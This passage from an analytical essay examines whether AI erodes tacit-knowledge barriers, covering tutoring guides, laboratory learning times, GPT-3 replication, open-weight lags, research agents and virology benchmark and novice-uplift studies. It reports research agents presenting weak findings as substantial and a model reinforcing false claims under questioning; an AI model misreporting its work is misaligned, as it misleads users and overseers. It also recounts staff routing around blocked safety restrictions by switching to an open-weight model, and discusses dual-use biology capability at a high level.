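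Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. In one version the model could write any number of steps, and in another it had to write three, like the interviewed experts. For comparison, the model also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations.

The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups, four of which received a guide. Everyone saw the same three examples of good replies, and the groups with a guide also saw how some of its steps applied to those examples. Each person then wrote replies to five new mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained.

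GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, meaning how well it led the child to correct the mistake, and from 0 to 10 for caring. The gap between novice and expert was the average of the two differences in score:

- gap = ½ × [(expert usefulness − novice usefulness) + (expert caring − novice caring)]

A gap of zero means that the novices scored as well as the experienced teachers did on the same mistakes.

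| Guide that the novices received | Novices | Estimated gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| Model's guide, written without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| Model's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| Experts' own three-step account | 87 | 0.429 |
| Model's guide from conversations, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.088 |

The unrestricted guide from conversations did better than every alternative, including the experts' own account, which it beat by about half a point. The gap between its readers and experts was small and negative, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.784 to 0.607, so the true gap could still be over half a point in the experts' favour. Cho and colleagues do not claim that the two groups were equal.

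The model's guide outperformed the experts' account mainly in how caring the novices' replies were. Novices with the guide closed the caring gap by 0.818 points more than those with the experts' account, while the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The guide's second step was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and its last was to end with encouragement. About 60% of replies from novices with this guide opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guide came from the model alone.

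The interviewed experts had mentioned encouragement, so Cho and colleagues go too far in reading the result as support for Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. The experts' account listed "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student", but among about ten options under each heading, so a novice had little reason to pick them out. The experts apparently could say what mattered but did not say how much, which is again a mismatch of saliences. The missing knowledge was relational, and one plain sentence was enough to supply it.

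Another test in the paper supports this. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from college web pages on correcting students worked about as well overall as the guide drawn from conversations. Replies based on the tips were less useful but at least as caring, so the advice to be kind was already public. The model's more distinctive contribution was advice specific to teaching arithmetic, but its guide did not clearly lead to more useful replies than what the experts had said in their interviews.

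The scoring also needs some caution. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings agreed with the model's fairly well on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54). In the test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, it scored within about 0.04 points of the experienced teachers even without a guide. Either GPT-4o was already as good as the teachers at this task, or the scale misses some of what makes the teachers good.

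The researchers also dropped people who could not recognise which steps had been in their guide or who had not followed the instructions. This removed 13 of the 100 recruits given the experts' account and 9 of the 100 given the best guide, but only one of the 100 given no guide. Removing inattentive people mainly from the guided groups would make any guide look somewhat better than none, but it is less likely to explain the difference between the two guides.

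With those reservations, the experiment recovered a useful emphasis from experts' behaviour, which interviews often fail to do, and passed it to novices in a single short session. The model's guides were unreliable when they drew on only one to three conversations, and guides from Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did not help. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the novices remembered anything later.

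Tutoring by text is also a nearly ideal subject for this method, because the expert works entirely in words and the transcript captures all of them. A laboratory notebook records what someone did and found, but not how hard they pressed or what made them stop and look again. Applying the method to manual work would require a much more detailed record, and the reader would then have to turn the resulting sentence back into a movement.

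### What communications technology erodes

The contrast between tutoring and manual work fits an argument that biosecurity researchers made before people could ask language models questions. *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014) says that science and technology, especially communications technology, have contributed to the "partial erosion of aspects of tacit knowledge".

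By their definition, weak tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of "inability, unwillingness, or practicality". The practical obstacles are the easiest to remove, since a website has room for the details that a printed journal cuts, and a scientist can answer a stranger's question in a minute. Unwillingness may weaken as more researchers share their data and methods openly. A faster connection helps much less with somatic knowledge, which people still have to gain through practice. Cheap video calls might help a scattered team build communal knowledge, but an outsider who reads the team's messages would probably get only part of it.

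The Nature editorial contrasts Revill and Jefferson's view with the argument about uninventing the bomb, because in the life sciences access to unwritten know-how is spreading, not dwindling. It says that as tacit knowledge becomes explicit, "barriers are demolished". Revill and Jefferson are more careful, saying that tacit knowledge may still be an important limit on what unskilled people can do with new technology. They argue that analysts who ignore it will misjudge the threat. An analyst could misjudge the threat just as easily by treating the barrier as permanent.

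### How long laboratory skills take to learn

In October 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, which tries to put times on different skills. The paper objects to using one term for everything from handling a pipette to a senior scientist's intuition, and ranks the skills from routine work to expert judgement.

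| Class of skill | What it involves | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate movements with a clear test of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a workflow | Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting familiar problems whose remedies are on record | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting it to local equipment, scale and conditions | Months to years |
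| Diagnosing new failures | Finding causes that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices. But they think its difficulty has led people to overestimate how hard the skills higher up the table are, and that security policy therefore relies too much on inexperience as a safeguard. They argue that basic training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

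Olvera worries instead that assessments of AI risk neglect how people learn biology at the bench. She argues that they learn it by apprenticeship, more as they learn plumbing or surgery than most sciences. An instruction to handle a sample gently is of little use to someone who has never felt what "gently" means for that material. If the difficult part of the work is finding information, AI changes a lot. If it is feel and judgement, she expects AI to contribute less "at least for now", though she adds that "none of these difficulties is permanent".

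Olvera and SecureBio disagree less than they seem to. Olvera writes that students sometimes need 50 or more attempts before they can pipette properly. If an attempt takes ten minutes, 50 of them take a little over eight hours, well within SecureBio's estimate of "days". Both also agree that instructions are widely available and that good judgement takes years to develop. Some of the disagreement comes from how they classify skills. Olvera counts noticing that a sample looks wrong as part of expert judgement, whereas SecureBio would put much of it under recognising common failures, which it expects people to learn in weeks or months.

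The sources disagree about what a novice can learn alone. SecureBio allows weeks for learning manual techniques without supervision. Olvera says that a person working in an improvised laboratory would often not know what they were missing, and might not understand for weeks, if ever, why their work had failed. Olvera also calls biology especially unforgiving, but Jia and colleagues say that many protocols leave room for mistakes. Both could be right, but about different procedures, since Olvera's examples are mostly fragile materials. Researchers could settle both disagreements by giving beginners ordinary, harmless procedures and recording how long they take and how often they fail.

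The remaining disagreement is about which skills are necessary. Jia and colleagues argue that a dangerous result may not require some kinds of expert judgement, however hard they are to acquire. Olvera thinks that every step requires dozens of small judgements and that difficulties at one step affect the others. This disagreement can't be settled with a table of learning times, because the answer depends on the task.

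The row on adapting a procedure may be the most important for this argument. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers adaptation unavoidable, and she describes a Soviet plant that needed three more years to adapt another institute's process, even after the people who had developed it came to help. That was industrial production, so a small laboratory might adapt a simple procedure much faster. But if she is right that adaptation is unavoidable, every group needs a skill that SecureBio itself expects to take months to years to learn, and quick progress on manual techniques would not shorten the whole task by much.

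SecureBio estimated its learning times from its staff's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is a reasonable basis for a first ranking but a weak one for exact durations. People who stayed in laboratory work are those whose training succeeded, and after years of practice they may forget what once confused them. Most scientists also learn under supervision, so the estimate for learning without it probably draws on the least experience. Olvera relies on conversations with working biologists, who may stress the difficulty of their craft much as weapons designers did, and she gives no learning times to compare with SecureBio's.

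Jia and colleagues support their estimates by citing how many people have learned the basics. American institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter iGEM each year. The degrees show that many people can learn basic skills, but those graduates had teachers, equipment and several years of study.

The iGEM competition is weaker evidence than it looks that unwritten skill has become easier to acquire. Jefferson and colleagues report that its teams typically receive considerable guidance from senior academics, and that students with biological training do most of the daily laboratory work. One student on another team planned to do some laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics and apply them. A team can therefore succeed without every member learning to work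 in a laboratory. SecureBio's example of teenagers who engineered bacteria at home is closer to unsupervised learning, but nobody knows how many others tried and stopped.

Widespread training can also make it easier for a group to include someone with the basic skills, even if beginners learn no faster than before. Dennis points out that American experimental physicists of the 1930s had nearly all built amateur radios, so they could already solder, trace faults and read circuit diagrams before the Manhattan Project needed those skills. This effect matters when assessing a small group, though not when assessing a lone novice.

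Trials with beginners are better evidence than either side's experience, if researchers look at why people failed. Novices can fail because they lack manual skill or because their instructions are wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that language models had often given incorrect advice in a 2025 trial.

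## Reproducing and using AI systems from papers, code and weights

How much a group gains when it tries to copy an AI system depends on what the developer releases. AI systems should be easier to copy than lasers or bombs because they are software. Making one takes no manual skill, and a developer can write the procedure as a program that another group's computers will carry out exactly. Yet after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, almost two years passed before a group trying to match it announced success.

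Developers train a language model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The final numbers are the model's weights, and they determine how it behaves. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download.

| Release | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, the results and some of the settings | Working programs, data, and an account of what failed |
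| Code | A procedure that a computer can carry out | Enough computers, data, and changes to suit different hardware |
| Training log | A record of failures and of what the team did about them | Judgement about failures that the log doesn't cover |
| Weights | The finished model | The ability to make the next one |

Papers, code and logs help a group to train a model of its own, while weights let it skip the training.

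### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, so customers could use the model only through the company's own service. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces how others caught up. DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, finished a better model called Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to match GPT-3, after 23 months.

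Neither figure measures how long the copying took. DeepMind had started building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, though one of its researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind also kept Gopher quiet until December 2021, so for a year an outsider would have concluded that it had not caught up. Meta's project took about 78 days from its start to a trained model, and publication followed about four months later, so roughly sixteen of the 23 months had passed before Meta began.

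Cottier's estimates for the two projects show what had changed by then.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |

The total cost of GPT-3 is very uncertain, ranging from $15 million to $130 million. Much of the fall in cost came from newer processors, which were up to six times as efficient. The chip company Nvidia had also published software for training large models on thousands of processors at once, and Meta used it. A group that waited would have found the task cheaper and easier.

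Cottier ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle and expertise as the next. Data and ideas mattered less, because data was much cheaper and most of the ideas were public. He estimates that computing for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. He acknowledges that salaries are a poor measure of scarce skill, since a group may be unable to find the right people at any salary it can afford.

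Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that a group with about $2 million for computing would have needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed, because they could afford less efficient training and more failed attempts. These figures come from a simple model that Cottier calls flawed.

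Cottier thinks the largest laboratories had enough computing power and skill to build a model like GPT-3. A former Google engineer told him that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that such a model might not have been a priority. Google seems to have lacked the conviction that a much larger model would be so much more useful. OpenAI's paper gave good evidence of this, much as Hiroshima showed other governments that a bomb would work. Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

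This makes the delay a risky measure of difficulty, because a count of successful copies can't distinguish groups that failed from groups that never tried. A reader of the case studies gave the example of Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation. It had not tried to train a large language model from scratch, but it employed people who had worked at OpenAI and could probably have reproduced GPT-3 if they had needed to. The same reader guessed that Anthropic, whose staff included people who had made GPT-3, had privately matched it by the middle of 2021. If so, experienced people reproduced GPT-3 long before Meta did.

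EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, is a better test of skill because it did try to replicate GPT-3. A cloud company lent it processors for free, and in February 2022 it announced a model that was trained with less than a third of the computing used for GPT-3 and performed clearly worse. Its main contributor at first told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more processors. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, he put the chance at 40–50%, so even he could not say with confidence whether the group had lacked processors or skill.

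Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had released its training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta, which had more experience, about two weeks sooner. These are guesses with wide ranges, and most of EleutherAI's contributors worked only part-time, so the same reduction in work would shorten its project by more months than it would for a full-time team. The settings that OpenAI did publish probably saved EleutherAI about two weeks.

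It is also doubtful that OPT-175B matched GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it scored within 2% of the original, and OPT-175B only just qualified. In January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta (2022) report in *OPT* that they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one test, even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service. They suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. A group that can't repeat the original measurement will find it hard to tell when its copy is as good as the original.

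### What Meta's logbook added

Along with the OPT-175B model, Meta published its code and its engineers' notes from building it, including what Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* calls "the full logbook". Companies rarely release such records, and this one shows how much work a short description of training leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 processors. They report that over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and that the team removed more than 100 machines from service. By one calculation, the job was running only 52 to 59% of the time. Training also became unstable several times, which made the model worse. The engineers then had to choose an earlier saved copy, change some settings and continue from there. Other changes they tried helped only partly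 or not at all.

Meta's initial training settings largely followed those OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Meta therefore didn't have to search for its own, but it still had to make changes during the run. The paper refers readers to the logbook for the exact details.

A finished paper can omit failed attempts that would be useful to someone copying the work. In one small example, the OPT paper states which mathematical function the model uses at one point in its calculations, as if this had been a free choice. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a set of notes by a reader, adds that the team could not get an alternative to work well with the number format it was using. Someone copying the model from the paper alone might try the same alternative and fail in the same way. Collins's term for this kind of knowledge is "relational".

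A team on its twentieth restart can see from the logbook that Meta needed many more. The count of attempts that Collins wanted from the sapphire experimenters would serve a similar purpose. *ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook, calls such logs "one of the best sources to learn from" for dealing with unstable training. That is an experienced reader's opinion, and measuring how much time a log saves would require comparing teams with and without one.

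A log covers only one team's problems on one set of machines, and a researcher told Cottier that companies have to design training around their own hardware. Practising on a small model doesn't fully prepare a team either. The engineering conference @Scale lists a talk on building OPT-175B whose topics include the limits of applying small experiments to large models. A group may therefore first meet some problems during the large training run, when mistakes are expensive.

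Software has since taken over some of this work, as a machine took over the skill of running PCR. When Meta later trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 processors, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and automatic systems handled 99% of the recoveries. But people still teach the rest from experience. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) ran a session that August for supercomputer users who might be new to training language models at scale. The slides describe it as "lessons-learned, not a survey", drawn from runs on the laboratory's machines.

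### How far open-weight models trail

Later models spread faster than GPT-3. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of programming tasks and estimates that an open-weight model took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2026 most estimates of the lag were between three and ten months, depending on what the researchers measured.

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. They compared models on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, they found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

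The four-month estimate uses a generous standard. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So four months is probably near the low end of reasonable estimates.

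*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, explains part of the difference. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Its authors suspect that developers of open-weight models do more to tune them to public tests, deliberately or not. They also found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. However, some measurements may overstate the lag, because testers often pay outside companies to run open-weight models, and these companies sometimes run them slightly badly.

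The lag also varies by subject and by release. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the Kimi model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, though one such result doesn't make the two models equal in general.

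None of these figures shows how quickly an inexperienced group could train such a model. The companies that publish leading open-weight models have large budgets and specialist staff, and may also have had help that no paper provides. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese news report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that in July 2026 the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies had improperly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the accusations are right, some of these companies' progress came from querying finished models instead of working from written descriptions of them.

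A group that could never train a leading model can download one of similar ability some months later, provided that some company still chooses to publish it. Companies can change their minds about publishing. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of their successor, Muse Spark.

### AI agents as research engineers

Cottier's second obstacle was expertise, and AI systems can now do some of the work that requires it. An AI agent is a model that can carry out a long task on a computer, such as writing and running programs, with little supervision. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far such agents get with a real research question.

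The study used two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each paper, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for processors, and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

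The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they had never judged the work good enough to accept in their own reviews. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

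Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But grader bias can't explain why both agents broke the conference's basic submission rules, and several of the faults are visible in the agents' records of their work.

A group copying a known system would suffer less from some of these faults than a group doing original research. Poor judgement about what is worth publishing would hardly matter, and the group could check each attempt against a fixed target, such as a published score. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks with such targets on which agents have reportedly outperformed human experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model.

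However, poor awareness of time and money would matter a great deal, and so would reluctance to abandon a failing approach. Meta's engineers repeatedly had to decide when to stop and how far to go back, and Cottier estimates that each day of training cost about $50,000. A six-day experiment can't show whether an agent could manage such a run for two months.

The agents' other users are mostly experts. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped carry out the later stages of a smaller model's training and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is accurate, saving time for people who could have done the work themselves is a different kind of uplift from enabling people who could not. Novices would also have to notice when an agent had settled for a poor result,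 and these agents presented weak findings as substantial ones.

### Weights compared with documents

The Soviet bomb designers still had to build a bomb from Fuchs's description, but someone who downloads model weights already has the finished model. The weights are the result of the whole training run, including the engineers' repairs for every failure they noticed, and the recipient doesn't need to know that those failures occurred.

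Weights, like a PCR machine, contain other people's skill, but they cost almost nothing to copy, whereas a company has to manufacture and sell each machine. Weights count as explicit knowledge, but nobody can read them as instructions for making a model. Someone who has the weights is in some ways like the Libyan government would have been if it had received a finished weapons system, able to use it but dependent on others for the next version. Cottier found little sign that published weights had sped up the development of more advanced models. Published weights did let more people study existing models and adapt them to particular tasks.

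The weights of a language model also differ from most stolen or published designs because the recipient can ask the model questions about other work. A company that offers a closed model through its own service can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The recipient can keep using that copy indefinitely, though without the developer's later improvements.

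Defenders can value this independence too. @IT reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked leading closed models for help, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the requests. The staff used Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead.

Running a model still takes hardware, and how much depends mainly on the model's size. The Chinese company Alibaba has published one model with 27 billion parameters and another with 2.4 trillion. Small models need much less hardware, but they are usually less capable. Kimi K3, among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, is too large for most users to run on their own machines, so they have to rent computers or pay a hosting company. Those companies can refuse service, although the user can then try another.

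Running a trained model takes much less skill than training one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that running BLOOM, an open-weight model about as large as GPT-3, would cost $240 a day on rented computers and produce 150 million words. He thought one excellent computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could set it up in three months. Producing text equal to 1% of all posts on Twitter for a year would have required about $160,000 in computing and a team of ten specialists.

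Hosting companies now do much of this work for their customers, but it isn't entirely routine yet. *How far behind are open models* warns that faults in a host's software can make a model slightly worse in ways that are hard to detect. An expert might spot the problem by comparing several hosts, but a novice would probably get worse answers and have no reason to suspect the host.

RedMonk argues, in an analysis described by @IT, that the practical question is whether a model is good enough for the job, not how far it trails the leader. It judged that open-weight models had reached a generally useful level by April 2026, or July at the latest. By the same reasoning, a lag of a few months delays an inexperienced group only until it can download a model good enough for its task. The group then keeps that help even if every company stops publishing weights. However, RedMonk was considering usefulness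 to businesses, and a model that satisfies a business may still give a novice poor advice in a laboratory.

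## What changes when the text can answer questions

A manual gives every reader the same text, whatever has gone wrong with their equipment. When the British laser builders got stuck, they telephoned a laboratory whose laser worked. A language model falls somewhere between the two. It can respond to questions about a particular person's equipment and what went wrong with it, but it has never built a laser. That could be a serious limitation, since two of Collins's laboratories learned nothing useful from an adviser who knew the details but had never built one. But a model's training text includes accounts by many people who did the work themselves.

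How much this helps depends on the question. Pottery is a harmless example that combines facts, manual skill and local conditions. Suppose a beginner has a wheel, clay, a small electric kiln and no teacher, and her bowls keep cracking across the base.

### Kinds of interactive help

The explanation for the cracks has probably been published, but in pieces. Part may be in a book on throwing pots, part in the clay supplier's data sheet and part in an old forum thread about somebody else's kiln. A model can find and combine these in a minute. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting calls the contrast with searching for them yourself "pretty stark", because most people would probably not find them.

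Strictly speaking, published knowledge is explicit, and it only seems tacit to a reader who doesn't know where to look. Combining sources therefore replaces the mildest form of relational tacit knowledge, where one document omits what another contains. It cannot supply what nobody has written down, such as the right amount of grease on the sapphire thread.

Explaining terms is a more modest use of a model. Potters call clay "leather-hard" when it is firm but still damp, and a beginner who has never heard the word can't follow an instruction that uses it. A model can define it, then define it again more simply. This gives her some of the vocabulary she would otherwise pick up by spending time with potters. That vocabulary is a small part of collective tacit knowledge. She still has to learn by touch when her own clay has reached that stage.

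Definitions may also leave a reader far from being able to act. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database and understood little of the results. The reporter thought Anthropic's model Claude could explain each term, but that piecing together enough to use the results would be exhausting.

Fitting general instructions to the user's situation may be worth more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers such adaptation unavoidable, and SecureBio expects people to need months or years to learn it. The book may say to dry bowls slowly without explaining how to do that in a hot shed, because its author could not foresee every reader's conditions. A model that is told about the shed can suggest covering the bowls loosely with plastic.

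However, the model has only her description of that shed. If one end of the drying shelf is above a heater and she doesn't think to mention it, the advice won't account for it. Collins's mismatched saliences can now occur in both directions, because the learner also has to realise which details the model needs. A model can't supply a team's shared knowledge of its own machines either.

The beginner may do better by showing a model a photograph of a cracked bowl. A curved crack in the base often means that the potter did not compress the clay enough or that the base dried more slowly than the walls, whereas a crack at the rim suggests other causes. A model that can interpret the photograph or a good description of the crack replaces part of what SecureBio calls recognising common failures. This is mostly relational knowledge, because experienced potters can explain these signs when asked.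 A photograph doesn't show how the clay felt on the wheel or what happened the day before, and if the model advises her to press harder, she still has to find out how hard. If the failure is new, the model may only be able to list familiar causes.

The last kind of help is raising a point the user did not ask about. A beginner who asks how hot to fire a glazed bowl also needs to hear that she should wipe the glaze off its foot, or the bowl will stick to the kiln shelf. She can't ask about a step she doesn't know about, so a model could do most to replace relational tacit knowledge by raising such points unprompted. The laser builders who put their capacitor on the bench needed this kind of help.

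Recent models do volunteer such points. In April 2026, three biologists at SecureBio, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning test versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When they asked it to compile complex procedures from published papers, it added advice on likely problems and noted where the papers differed. This was the testers' general impression rather than a count, so it doesn't show how often the model left out a warning a user would have needed. A long list of warnings can also make the important one hard to notice, as the details in Braginsky's book did.

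Good answers may reduce the amount of practice a beginner needs, because she can change the right thing after three cracked bowls instead of thirty, but they do not replace practice. The reduction will be smallest for purely physical skills such as centring clay on the wheel, where most failures are part of the learning.

### Wrong answers and poor questions

Potters measure firing with small cones that bend at known temperatures. Cone 06 bends at about 1,000°C and cone 6 at about 1,220°C. An experienced potter would notice at once if an answer left out the zero, but the answer would look reasonable to a beginner, who could melt a shelf of earthenware bowls by following it.

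Books contain mistakes like this too, but every reader sees the same mistake, so somebody eventually reports it. Only one person sees a wrong answer in a private conversation with a model, and she is using the model because she lacks the knowledge to check it.

Asking a model follow-up questions may not correct its mistakes. SecureBio's testers found that GPT-5.5 occasionally made claims about a publication that the publication did not support. When they questioned it further, it repeated and reinforced the false conclusion until they pointed out the error. They could do this because they could read the publication and judge it for themselves. A novice who only asked whether the model was sure would have become more confident in the false conclusion.

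A beginner can also ask the wrong question. If she wrongly blames her glaze for the cracks in a bowl, she may ask for a better glaze and get an excellent recipe for one. A teacher beside her would look at the bowl and ask about the clay. A model might ask too, but it has less information, and an accurate answer about glaze won't show her that she has misdiagnosed the problem.

Novices can partly make up for poor judgement by testing the advice. Bowls are cheap and cracks are easy to see, so the potter will find out within a week or two if a suggestion did not work. Testing was much harder for the sapphire experimenters, because for months a low reading could mean bad technique, a bad crystal or a result that had never been real. Interactive help is therefore likely to be most useful to novices when attempts are quick and cheap and their outcomes are obvious. When attempts are slow or their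 outcomes ambiguous, a novice may follow bad advice for a long time before suspecting it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known measure of whether models can give this kind of practical advice is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The original version has 322 questions about practical work and troubleshooting experiments, many with images. Its designers wanted questthat nobody could answer by searching the internet. They included methods that could be misused but left out overtly hazardous material.

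Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model answering gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten.

Scores therefore look lower than they would on an ordinary multiple-choice test. If every question had five statements and the answers to them were independent, someone who judged a fraction q of statements correctly would score q⁵. A score of 22% would then mean judging about 74% of statements correctly, and a score of 52% about 88%. Experts can therefore score low and still be right about most statements concerning their own experiments.

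| Date | Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Expert virologists, in their own specialities | Original test | 22.1% |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original test | 37.6% |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Original test | 43.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release | Original test | 52.0% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Version not specified | About 54% |
| 2026 | Experts | Revised test, text only | 21.1% |
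| 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Revised test, text only | 50.5% |
| 2026 | Beam (open-weight) | Revised test, text only | 52% |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Revised test, text only | 56.4% |

TIME reported the 2025 scores when the test appeared. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only questions had risen more than fourfold. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert who took the test, and SecureBio had previously seen only Gemini 3.1 Pro do this. The June figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

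The scores in the last four rows come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's own open-weight model with twelve others. They cover only the 107 questions without images in a revised test of 279, so the table is not evidence that GLM-5.2 has overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol. It does show that anyone can now download a model that scores more than twice as well as the experts on such questions.

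The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In a laboratory, a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague, look at the samples again and try something else the next day. The test fairly compares answers to written questions, but it is less fair as a comparison of experts and chatbots as sources of help.

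### Novices with and without models

A high score for a model doesn't show how much the model helps the person using it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tried to measure this with 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026). ("In silico" means on a computer.) The study was a joint project of SecureBio, Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. It is the source of the claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate.

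Ten of the novices had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without models, usually on one long design or coding task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most of the question sets to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices working with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. These were leading models in 2025, but later ones have overtaken them.

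Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The factor of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the paper's summary words it like a risk ratio. The paper gives it an odds-ratio confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, and the percentages agree:

- odds ratio of 4.16, starting from 5%: accuracy rises to 18%
- risk ratio of 4.16, starting from 5%: accuracy rises to 21%
- risk ratio from the rounded percentages: 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

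The assisted novices were about three and a half times as likely to be right. If the starting rate was 5%, the interval implies an accuracy between 12% and 27% with assistance. That is a large improvement, but most of their answers would still have been wrong.

The gain on the Virology Capabilities Test was larger than average. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, which is close to guessing, and 27.7% with models. Experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

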